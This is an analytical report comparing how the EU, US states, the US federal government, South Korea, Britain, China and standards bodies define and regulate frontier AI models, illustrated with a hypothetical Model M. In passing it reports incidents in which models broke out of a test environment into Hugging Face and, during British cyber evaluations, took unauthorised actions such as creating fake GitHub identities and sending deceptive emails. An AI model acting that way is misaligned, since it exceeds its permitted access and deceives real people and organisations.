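The Act describes these duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Providers that follow the Code have a straightforward way to show that they comply, and the Commission may take their commitments under it into account when it sets a fine. A provider that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. Meta declined to sign, as PPC Land reported in July 2025.

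Commitment 8 of the Code concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. M's developer would have to allocate four roles: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It would also have to give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". Published more than a year after the Code, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses how to interpret this commitment, drawing on practice in other safety-critical industries. A developer can therefore know that the upper tier applies to its model and still be unsure what one of its commitments involves.

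### The one-third rule for companies that modify a model

Many companies will adapt M for their own products, and the Act doesn't specify how much they can change before they become providers themselves. The Commission considers a company a provider if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It again uses compute as the indicative criterion, so a modification is probably significant enough if it used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

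A third of M's total compute is about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. If a software company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to adapt M to legal work, that is about 4% of the original compute, so the company does not become a provider.

This assumes that the company knows how much compute M took, which M's developer may keep secret. If a company cannot be expected to know the total and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In this example, that is almost twelve times lower, so the same modification of M now puts the software company above the threshold. The company has to notify the Commission and accept the duties of the upper tier, although its documentation, copyright policy and training summary need cover only the modification. Companies that plan to modify a model extensively should consider asking for its compute figure in the contract.

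The rule also treats the same training differently depending on who does it. The Commission counts everything a provider does to a model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's life, so M's reinforcement learning did not create a new model. If an outside company had done that training, its compute, about 21% of that used for pretraining, would have been too little to make it a provider under the rule, even if the training was what enabled M to work for a whole day.

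Someone might use a tiny fraction of the original compute to train M to stop refusing requests for help with cyberattacks. This could greatly change M's systemic risk, and because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still treat that person as a provider. They could not tell this from the compute calculation alone. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach one third and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

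### Compute as a proxy for ability

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". One reason is that training methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then in a little over two years a developer could train a model as capable as M with less than 10^25 FLOP, and the presumption would not apply to it.

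Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, can produce the same result without any wait. Suppose a model with 30 billion parameters is trained on 10 trillion tokens, 2 trillion of which M generated for that purpose. Training the small model takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Its developer must also count the computation M used to generate the text, unless the text is publicly available. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one, so this adds 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold. The guidelines exclude the 1.16 × 10^26 FLOP used to train M, even though much of the small model's ability came from that training. The small model would probably be weaker than M overall, but it might keep most of M's ability in a particular field, such as finding security flaws.

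A model can also become more capable after training if it spends longer on each problem or has better software around it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter, without any extra training compute. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) warned that some models below the threshold might pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or the "scaffolding" built around them.

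The threshold can also cover too many models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it in the following months. They could not all be among the most advanced in the world in the ordinary sense of the phrase.

Defenders of the threshold can reply that a developer knows a model's training compute before release, and knows it roughly before training starts, when there is no model yet to test for capabilities. Early notice gives officials time to ask questions before the public has access. Calculating compute also takes little work, and two people with the same records should get similar answers, whereas two graders using the Hendrycks battery might not.

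I find no good answer to this reply if the threshold is only a first filter.

The Act mostly uses it that way, because a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below 10^25. But it is easier to correct the error of wrongly including a model than the error of missing a dangerous one. A developer above the threshold must notify the Commission and has an incentive to point out a mistake. The developer of the small distilled model does not have to notify anyone, as the guidelines interpret the Act, so the Commission would have to discover on its own that the model was dangerous.

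### Whether the thresholds changed in 2026

The Act requires the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold when necessary, and to add benchmarks and other indicators, so that the rules keep up with the technology. The threshold was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act that month. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, but the official text shows no change to Article 51. The Commission doesn't appear to have revised its guidelines on GPAI models either. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the Commission's AI guidelines up to July 2026, and the only ones on GPAI models are from July 2025.

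LexisNexis's summary, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), describes an internal Commission note from February that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year but gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. By April, according to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

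Raising the threshold would be relatively easy. At 10^26, the figure that some American laws use, the tier would cover fewer models, and M would only just remain in it. With a 30% margin of error, M's developer could report 9 × 10^25 in good faith and stay out. A higher threshold would also still miss the distilled model, which would be even further below it. Better criteria for capabilities would help with that problem, but the Commission put off developing them.

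### Models that a developer keeps to itself

Most of the duties depend on a provider placing its model on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the definition of a GPAI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A company might therefore hope to avoid the rules by never selling M.

The Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly. Offering M through a chatbot or an app counts. So does using M internally, if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. If M's developer used M to decide which customers' accounts to suspend, the developer would probably have placed M on the market, even without selling access to it.

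Suppose instead that the developer uses M only to help design its successor. Recital 97, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. It also states that the relevant obligations should always apply to models with systemic risk, because of their potential for serious harm. Although this seems to count against the developer, only a GPAI model can belong to the systemic-risk tier, and the developer could reply that M is not one while it remains in research. A recital helps to interpret the Act but cannot override its definitions.

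Whether a developer owes duties for M may depend on its plans. The Commission expects notification from companies that are training a model "with a view to placing the model on the market", so a company that intends to sell M owes duties long before the launch. A company that never intends to sell it and works entirely outside Europe has a much better argument that it owes none. Yet the sponsors of the American and British bills are worried about automated AI research inside companies.

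An incident in July 2026 showed that a model can do damage during testing. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to be more active.

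### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models and order a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials can evaluate a model before its release. Providers that placed a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

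The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office expected providers to have already checked their models against the criteria for both tiers, and it sent additional questions to providers of models with systemic risk. Classification therefore still begins with the provider's own assessment, but officials can now ask how the provider reached it.

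In September, a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that Regnier also said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to raise a possible recall in connection with specific incidents.

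The Commission may not have enough staff to examine many models closely. The unit that evaluates them had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If tens of models are above 10^25 FLOP, the unit has at most a few people for each, and examining models that are in the tier only because the threshold is old leaves less time for models like M.

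## How the United States and other countries define frontier models

The EU presumes that a model belongs in its upper tier if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The US federal government relies on a secret test of hacking ability. Britain tests models but has no legal category for them, and China mainly regulates services offered to the public. Whether a model counts as a frontier model can depend on how its training compute is calculated under a statute, or on whether its developer publishes its parameters.

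### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks, so the definition selects the largest models in a general class (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Developers calculate the number of operations themselves. If the state attorney general disputes the result, a court decides.

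The act has two levels of duties. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short report on matters such as intended uses when it releases one, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer that, counting its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of frontier models. Those summaries cover a case that the EU rules handle poorly, in which a developer keeps a model to itself and uses it to design the next one.

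The act's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. If M's developer earned $400 million last year, it would have to publish a report on M but would face no civil penalty under the act for failing to do so. Revenue is a fair guide to which companies can afford compliance staff, but it doesn't reliably indicate danger, because M is just as good at breaking into networks whoever owns it.

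A company cannot reuse its EU procedures unchanged to meet California's duties. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the two regimes which found that "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", the categories those duties depend on, have no direct counterpart in the AI Act. The same comparison found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

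New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The legislature's version would have applied to developers that spent more than $100 million on training compute. The amended act instead uses California's $500 million revenue test and keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

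*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) connects both states' terms with a recent push in Europe and America to define general-purpose models. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 against what the White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" created by varying state laws. Because these two states use the same figure, a developer can at least classify M once for both, though it will have different deadlines for reporting incidents.

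### Which computation counts towards 10^26

M is a frontier model under California's SB 53, which counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. M's pretraining took 9.6 × 10^25 operations, 4 percent less than the threshold of 10^26, but its reinforcement learning added 2 × 10^25, which brings the total to 1.16 × 10^26.

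The result depends on small differences. If M's developer had trained it on 42 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion, pretraining alone would have crossed the threshold. As it is, adding only a fifth of the computation used for M's reinforcement learning brings the total to 10^26. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts its parameters according to how well each attempt scored. Generating the attempts can use most of the computation. If the adjustments used only 15 percent of it, and the developer argued that only they counted as training, M's total would be 9.9 × 10^25, just below the threshold. That argument would probably fail in California, because the act refers to computing for reinforcement learning as a whole. It might have a better chance under S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which has the same threshold but no such rule.

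Dividing the work between two companies causes a harder problem. Suppose one company pretrains M using 9.6 × 10^25 operations and sells it to another, which uses 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but SB 53 treats a person as a frontier developer only if that person used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet it. On a natural reading, neither company qualifies, so M would be a frontier model without a frontier developer, and nobody would owe the duties. A court might reject this result if the companies had arranged the sale to avoid the law, but they would have a reasonable argument based on the wording.

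### The federal order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which introduced the term "covered frontier model". In the text on the White House website, Trump directs agencies to create a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how good AI models are at advanced cyber tasks, and to determine the threshold for the designation. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for code-breaking and electronic intelligence, must make this determination in consultation with other officials. The order doesn't mention training compute.

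The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model". The benchmark and its threshold will determine which models are covered, and officials share the threshold only with developers and researchers "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

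The order is also slightly unclear about what the NSA director determines. It refers to "such a determination" just after mentioning the threshold, which could mean choosing the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, and objects that if the same official sets and applies the standard, no outside expert could catch a mistake.

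Meeting the threshold creates no duty. Under a voluntary framework, a developer may ask whether a model in development qualifies, and may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. That period ends when the partners get access, which may be well before the public does. The developer can also help choose the partners. The order expressly bars using these provisions to create a licensing requirement. An article in Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created one without authority from Congress, and the order invokes none.

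Officials finished the framework by its August deadline but didn't publish it. According to people briefed at the White House, it defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Both phrases might just describe models that pass the classified benchmark. If they are separate conditions, a model that passes the benchmark would also have to meet two vague criteria to be covered.

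The exclusion of open models is the easiest part of the definition for outsiders to apply. If M's developer published M's parameters, M would fall outside the framework however good it was at hacking. Nolan (2026) observes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that this also leaves out the open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most. The exclusion makes some sense for Chinese models, because American officials can hardly review them before release if their developers don't cooperate. It makes less sense for an American developer that plans to publish a model's parameters. An early review would be especially useful in that case, because nobody can withdraw the parameters once other people have copied them.

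Some smaller companies dislike being left out because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Unlike many proposals, the framework reportedly limits employees' access to a model during the 30-day review, so a participating company could not freely use the model for its own research during that time.

### What officials have done since June

The administration's first major intervention came before the benchmark was due. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary and says it was apparently prompted by Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way to get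 past a model's safeguards. The decision didn't rest on formal testing or an agreed threshold. Because the restriction was imposed under export control law, it didn't depend on whether either model was a covered frontier model.

Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, although it had planned open access. Officials cleared a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research and advocacy organisation, concludes that the voluntary scheme is really a licensing system, because a company that has watched officials restrict a competitor's models will hesitate to refuse a request. The inference is reasonable, though OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate, and both events happened before the framework existed. They are good evidence that the government can delay a release, but not of how well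 the benchmark separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

Later evidence is harder to assess because so much of it is secret. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the framework and related records (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The administration declined to produce the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

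Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government's index lists 30 records, including a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. The government cites several exemptions for that document, including Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects classified information. Yet the June order classified only the benchmarking process, and in August a White House official had defended keeping the framework private by telling Axios that the government need not "broadcast" everything unclassified. If Bot Mutiny's account is right, officials now treat at least part of the framework as classified too.

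In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but he did not name them. He also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and that the administration asked companies to pause work on mathematics that could help break encryption. Officials could make that request without deciding whether any model was covered, because it concerned a particular line of research. Whether the benchmark played a part in the rejections is unknown.

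### A secret test or a public number

The federal benchmark has an advantage over California's threshold because it measures an ability that people worry about. The small distilled model described earlier might keep most of M's hacking skill, but SB 53 would not cover it. An NSA test could cover it if the developer submitted the model and kept its parameters private. The benchmark could also leave out a huge model that was bad at hacking, which California's threshold would cover.

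But the order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that was unremarkable at hacking but could help someone make a biological virus might score below the threshold. The framework would then cover it only if it qualified some other way, perhaps under the undefined phrase about national security. Compute doesn't measure biological skill either, but a high enough total brings a model under California's rules regardless of which dangers it poses.

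Secrecy makes it harder for companies to plan. A developer can estimate M's compute before training starts, but the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified criteria. The order partly solves this by letting them ask about models still under development. They would have to rely on the answer, since they might not learn how officials had reached it. Competitors could not tell whether officials had applied the same threshold to everyone. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as something the public did not know.

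The case for secrecy is much stronger for the test questions than for the threshold. If the NSA published its hacking tasks, developers could train on them, and criminals and foreign governments could learn which attacks the agency considers important. Describing the required level would reveal less. For example, the NSA could say that a covered model can take over a defended company network without human help, but keep the particular network secret. A developer might train its model to stop just below the published level, but that is also a risk with California's number.

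The Federation of American Scientists proposes a way to check the benchmark without publishing it. Research centres that already work for the Defense Department, such as MITRE's and Lincoln Laboratory, could assess the evaluation standards. Their staff have experience with classified work, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The review would take more time and money, but it would probably catch some errors and make favouritism harder to hide.

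A secret threshold is tolerable when the only consequence of crossing it is an invitation to cooperate. It is much harder to defend if officials use it to stop a company from releasing a model, because the company can't argue that its model is below a threshold it has never seen. VandeHei's report suggests that the scheme may already have moved somewhat toward blocking releases. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, told Fortune that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Moving the decision to such an agency might make a public threshold more likely, but would not guarantee one.

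### South Korea

South Korea combines a public numerical threshold with official judgment. Under its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, safety duties apply to systems that meet three conditions. A system must cross the enforcement decree's threshold of 10^26 cumulative operations, use the most advanced technology of its time, and be capable of affecting people's lives, safety or fundamental rights widely and seriously. The Ministry of Science and ICT administers the rules and has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

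Developers of covered systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and set up a way to manage them. Schwab and colleagues found that only South Korea and the EU have binding, economy-wide duties of this kind that apply to developers of general-purpose models. South Korea's duties apply to "AI business operators", a category that also includes deployers.

M meets the compute threshold because "cumulative" presumably includes reinforcement learning. M also outperforms most experts at cyber tasks, so the ministry could easily find that it might seriously affect people's safety. It is less clear whether M uses the most advanced technology of its time. Like the EU's comparison with other advanced models, this condition may become harder for M to meet as competitors improve. The extra conditions can exclude a large but mediocre model that a compute threshold alone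 would cover, but they can't bring in a small distilled model that falls below the threshold.

### Britain's tests without a category

British law has no category of frontier model. The AI Security Institute tests advanced models with their developers' cooperation, and it decides which to test without first classifying them. If its staff are worried about a small model that is good at hacking, they can test it however little compute was used to train it.

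The institute's cyber evaluations in July 2026 found behaviour that a compute figure could not have revealed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to Nolan. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute attributed the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours. It had also given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards for the test, so the count doesn't show how often the released products would behave this way.

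These results created no legal duty. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had given almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample the power to act on their findings. They also counted ten British provisions for public authorities to assess systemic risk, about a third of all such provisions in the study. Britain is therefore unusually well placed to learn that M is dangerous, but it would have to ask the developer to act or find another law to use. A statutory category would help only if Parliament attached duties to it. Parliament could also let the institute or a minister act directly on test results, and would then not need to define a frontier model.

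### China's rules for public services

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services that offer generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They don't apply to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Neither the scope of the rules nor these extra requirements depend on a compute threshold. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees the assessments and filings.

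In practice, the regulator requires a company that offers the public its own model to go through the full filing process. An app that connects directly to someone else's model, when that model has already been filed, needs only a simpler registration with the local authorities. This distinction resembles the one between model and system, but it determines which procedure a company follows and doesn't measure how capable the model is.

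The Interim Measures would therefore cover M if its developer launched it as a chatbot in China, and they would also cover a much weaker chatbot. They would not apply if a Chinese laboratory used M only for its own research, however dangerous M was. This distinction makes sense for a government concerned mainly with what the public reads and sees, but it leaves out the most important case for someone worried about automated AI research or cyberattacks. It is easy to apply, because officials can usually tell whether a company has opened a service to the public.

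### Definitions in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues published the widest comparison in August 2026. They studied the EU and 19 countries or territories that they call AI middle powers, meaning places that matter to how AI is used but have no frontier developer of their own. They used California's threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which places have a frontier developer. France and Canada stayed in the sample because the estimated compute for Mistral AI's and Cohere's models is below that threshold.

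Five researchers collected the material between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They began with OECD and UNESCO inventories, then searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites, using the same search terms throughout. They accepted only primary texts, and didn't count a law or policy as having a definition if it only mentioned "generative AI" or defined AI in general. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. The researchers excluded defence and national security because many of those rules are secret, so they would have left out a scheme like the NSA's benchmark even if a country in the sample had one.

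This search produced 101 laws, policies and other documents, of which 42 contained a definition, and 52 definitions altogether. Schwab and colleagues compared them with six features, or "dimensions", of general-purpose AI:

1. large scale, in parameters or compute
2. ability to perform a variety of tasks
3. training on vast amounts of unlabelled data
4. use as a foundation for other AI systems
5. advanced capability compared with the state of the art
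6. potential for high impact because of reach and risk

A jurisdiction gets a point for each feature that appears in at least one of its definitions.

| Score out of 6 | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| 6 | European Union |
| 5 | Australia |
| 4 | India, Japan, South Korea, United Arab Emirates |
| 3 | Brazil, Kenya, Singapore, United Kingdom |
| 2 | Israel |
| 1 | Chile, France, Germany |
| 0 | Canada, Nigeria, Taiwan |
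| No definition | Peru, South Africa, Switzerland |

France and Germany score 1 when only their domestic definitions are counted, though EU law also applies in both. Canada, Nigeria and Taiwan score 0 because they define generative AI by what it produces, such as text or images.

The scores show how many of the six features the definitions mention, not how well the definitions work. Britain and Japan have six definitions each, so they had more chances to score than Israel, which has one. The EU got full marks partly because Schwab and colleagues based their list of features on the EU AI Act, among other sources, as they acknowledge. South Korea scores 4 but gets no point for the ability to perform a variety of tasks, the feature closest to the "general" in AGI. Yet developers have a clearer starting point in its law than in Australia's definitions, because the law includes a number.

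That is unusual, because 15 of the 17 jurisdictions with a definition cover a model only if it matches a written description or produces a certain kind of content. South Korea and the EU also use a quantitative threshold and allow officials to designate a model. In the other 15, M's developer would have to compare M with a description without knowing whether the regulator would agree.

Many of the definitions also don't make clear whether they cover a model, a system or a service. About half of the 52 describe a model. Four describe a system as the EU AI Act uses the term, and another eight use the word "system" but list properties of a model. Five name both a model and a system, two define a service, and eight refer only to "AI" or "technology". Which of these a definition covers can determine whether the duties fall on M's developer or on a company that builds a product on M. The EU is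 the only jurisdiction in the study that distinguishes models from systems in binding law.

Of the 20 binding laws and rules in the study, 15 impose obligations without defining general-purpose AI or anything similar, while nearly half of the non-binding documents include such a definition. Schwab and colleagues treat this as a mismatch, but some of it may be harmless. A ban on using AI to make sexual images of children, for example, can work without saying how general the AI must be. The lack of a definition is more serious for a duty to test the most capable models, because someone has to know which models those are.

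### Where Model M stands

The answers for M depend partly on its developer. Those in the table are for a company that sells access to M in every place listed, keeps the parameters private, did all the training itself and earns more than $500 million a year.

| Framework and status, December 2026 | Trigger | Who decides | Main consequence | Model M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | More than 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning | Developer first; courts if the attorney general sues | Publish a risk framework and reports; report incidents | Covered |
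| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | Developer first; state officials and courts | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | Not yet; covered from January |
| US Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Classified cyber threshold; reportedly closed models only | NSA director | Invitation to give the government early access | Undecided; exempt if its parameters were public |
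| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force) | 10^26 operations, advanced technology and serious potential impact | Ministry of Science and ICT | Assess and manage risks | Undecided, but probably covered |
| United Kingdom (no statutory category) | None | AI Security Institute chooses what to test | Testing by agreement | No duty as a frontier model |
| China's Interim Measures (in force) | Generative AI service open to the public | Cyberspace Administration of China | Security assessment and filing, if the service can influence public opinion | Covered as a public service; exempt if used only internally |

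## How standards bodies and the OECD describe general capability

A developer who has to interpret a phrase such as "a wide range of tasks" might look to technical standards for a more exact definition. A standard is a document in which experts agree on how to name, do or measure something. Companies normally follow standards by choice, but a statute or contract can give one legal force by citing it, as building rules do with fire tests.

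An AI standard can supply a vocabulary, a procedure for managing risk, or a test. Lawmakers already use the procedures. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, offered a legal defence to some companies that followed a recognised risk-management framework. A law on AGI would mainly need a test, and standards bodies have made much less progress on tests.

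### The international vocabulary

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the main AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). It treats AGI as a synonym for "general AI", which it defines as a type of AI system that "addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance". It defines narrow AI as a type "focused on defined tasks to address a specific problem".

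A note to the AGI entry adds that people often use the term "in a stronger sense", for systems that can perform every task a human can. A system built on Model M would probably be AGI under the main definition, for the same reason that M is a GPAI model in the EU. It would not be AGI in the stronger sense, because ISO/IEC counts physical actions as tasks and M is unreliable at some of them. If an investor promised a company another payment when it builds "AGI as defined in ISO/IEC 22989", the investor would presumably have the stronger sense in mind, but on the natural reading M would trigger the payment, and a much weaker chatbot might too.

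General and narrow AI are also not exact opposites, because general AI is defined by a system's range and narrow AI by its focus. Both definitions classify systems rather than models, so a company that used M only to sort customers' emails would have built a narrow AI system around a model that can do far more.

The ISO/IEC vocabulary is stricter about autonomy than most AGI definitions. Under it, a system is autonomous only if it can change its goal or its intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that functions without human intervention under specified conditions is "automated". M, which works alone for a day on whatever task someone gives it, may be only automated. Applying this vocabulary to "highly autonomous systems" in OpenAI's Charter would make the Charter's definition of AGI much more demanding than most readers assume.

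ISO and IEC published these entries in July 2022, four months before the launch of ChatGPT. An April 2024 catalogue record shows an amendment to the standard, on generative AI, in development. People define generative AI by what a system produces, so the amendment could easily leave the AGI entry unchanged. In June 2026, Serbia's standards institute still listed the 2022 edition as published.

### Whether "a broad range of tasks" can be tested

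Anyone can test a system on a single task after naming the task and choosing a pass mark. ISO/IEC defines a task as an action required to achieve a specific goal, and performance as a "measurable result", which may be qualitative. Neither definition gives a way to count tasks. Translation between 50 languages could count as one task or as 2,450, one for each language pair in each direction. The standard's examples of tasks include classification, ranking and clustering, all of which an ordinary statistics package can do.

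"Satisfactory" is just as open to interpretation, because it depends on who has to be satisfied. A translation that is good enough for a tourist may be useless in court. The definition doesn't mention humans, so it at least avoids the question of which humans to compare a system with.

A regulator could make the definition testable by publishing a list of 200 tasks from many fields, setting a pass mark for each, and requiring a system to pass 150. But the regulator's list and pass marks would then determine which systems were AGI, and another regulator could follow the same standard and reach the opposite result about the same system. This is a fair objection to using the definition as a legal trigger, but not to the standard itself, because ISO and IEC wrote it to help people communicate and to support the development of other standards, neither of which requires a pass mark.

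### Procedures that apply whatever a system can do

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies and procedures, not software. An organisation that develops, provides or uses AI has to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, check whether its precautions work, and correct them if they don't. Outside auditors can certify that it does so.

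The standard applies in the same way to M's developer and to a streaming company that recommends films. Both could earn a certificate, but it would show only that each had a process for dealing with the risks it had identified, not that one of them owned a model that could break into a bank.

The US standards agency, NIST, takes a similar approach in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital using M to summarise patients' notes would map the risk by working out who relies on the summaries and what could go wrong. It would measure how often a summary leaves out an allergy, and manage the problem by having a nurse check every summary. Governing includes deciding who is responsible for these steps. A bank using M to draft letters would follow the same steps but take different precautions.

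This makes the framework easy to apply without a definition of AGI. The hospital needs to know whether M omits allergies, and this would matter just as much if everyone agreed that M was an AGI. I suspect this is the right way for most organisations that use AI to think about risk.

This approach works less well for dangers that come from the model itself rather than from a particular use. M is equally good at hacking whether the hospital or the bank is using it, but neither has much reason to test for this, and probably neither has the staff. M's developer could run such a test under either framework. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI lists twelve risks to consider, including easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons. But the developer would choose the test and decide how much risk to accept, and neither document sets a level of ability at which stronger safeguards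 should apply. Two developers could therefore follow the same framework conscientiously and make opposite decisions about releasing equally dangerous models.

### European standards under the AI Act

Standards have more legal weight under the EU AI Act. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the AI standards through a joint committee called JTC 21.

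The Commission's request to the standards bodies concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets credit. It covers subjects including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, but not GPAI models. If a recruitment firm built M into a product for ranking candidates, the standards would apply to the product, but they would not help anyone decide whether M was general or belonged in the systemic-risk tier.

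CEN and CENELEC also missed the original April 2025 deadline for the standards. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards available by the end of 2026. A draft on quality management was the first to go out for public comment. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules, giving the committee more time.

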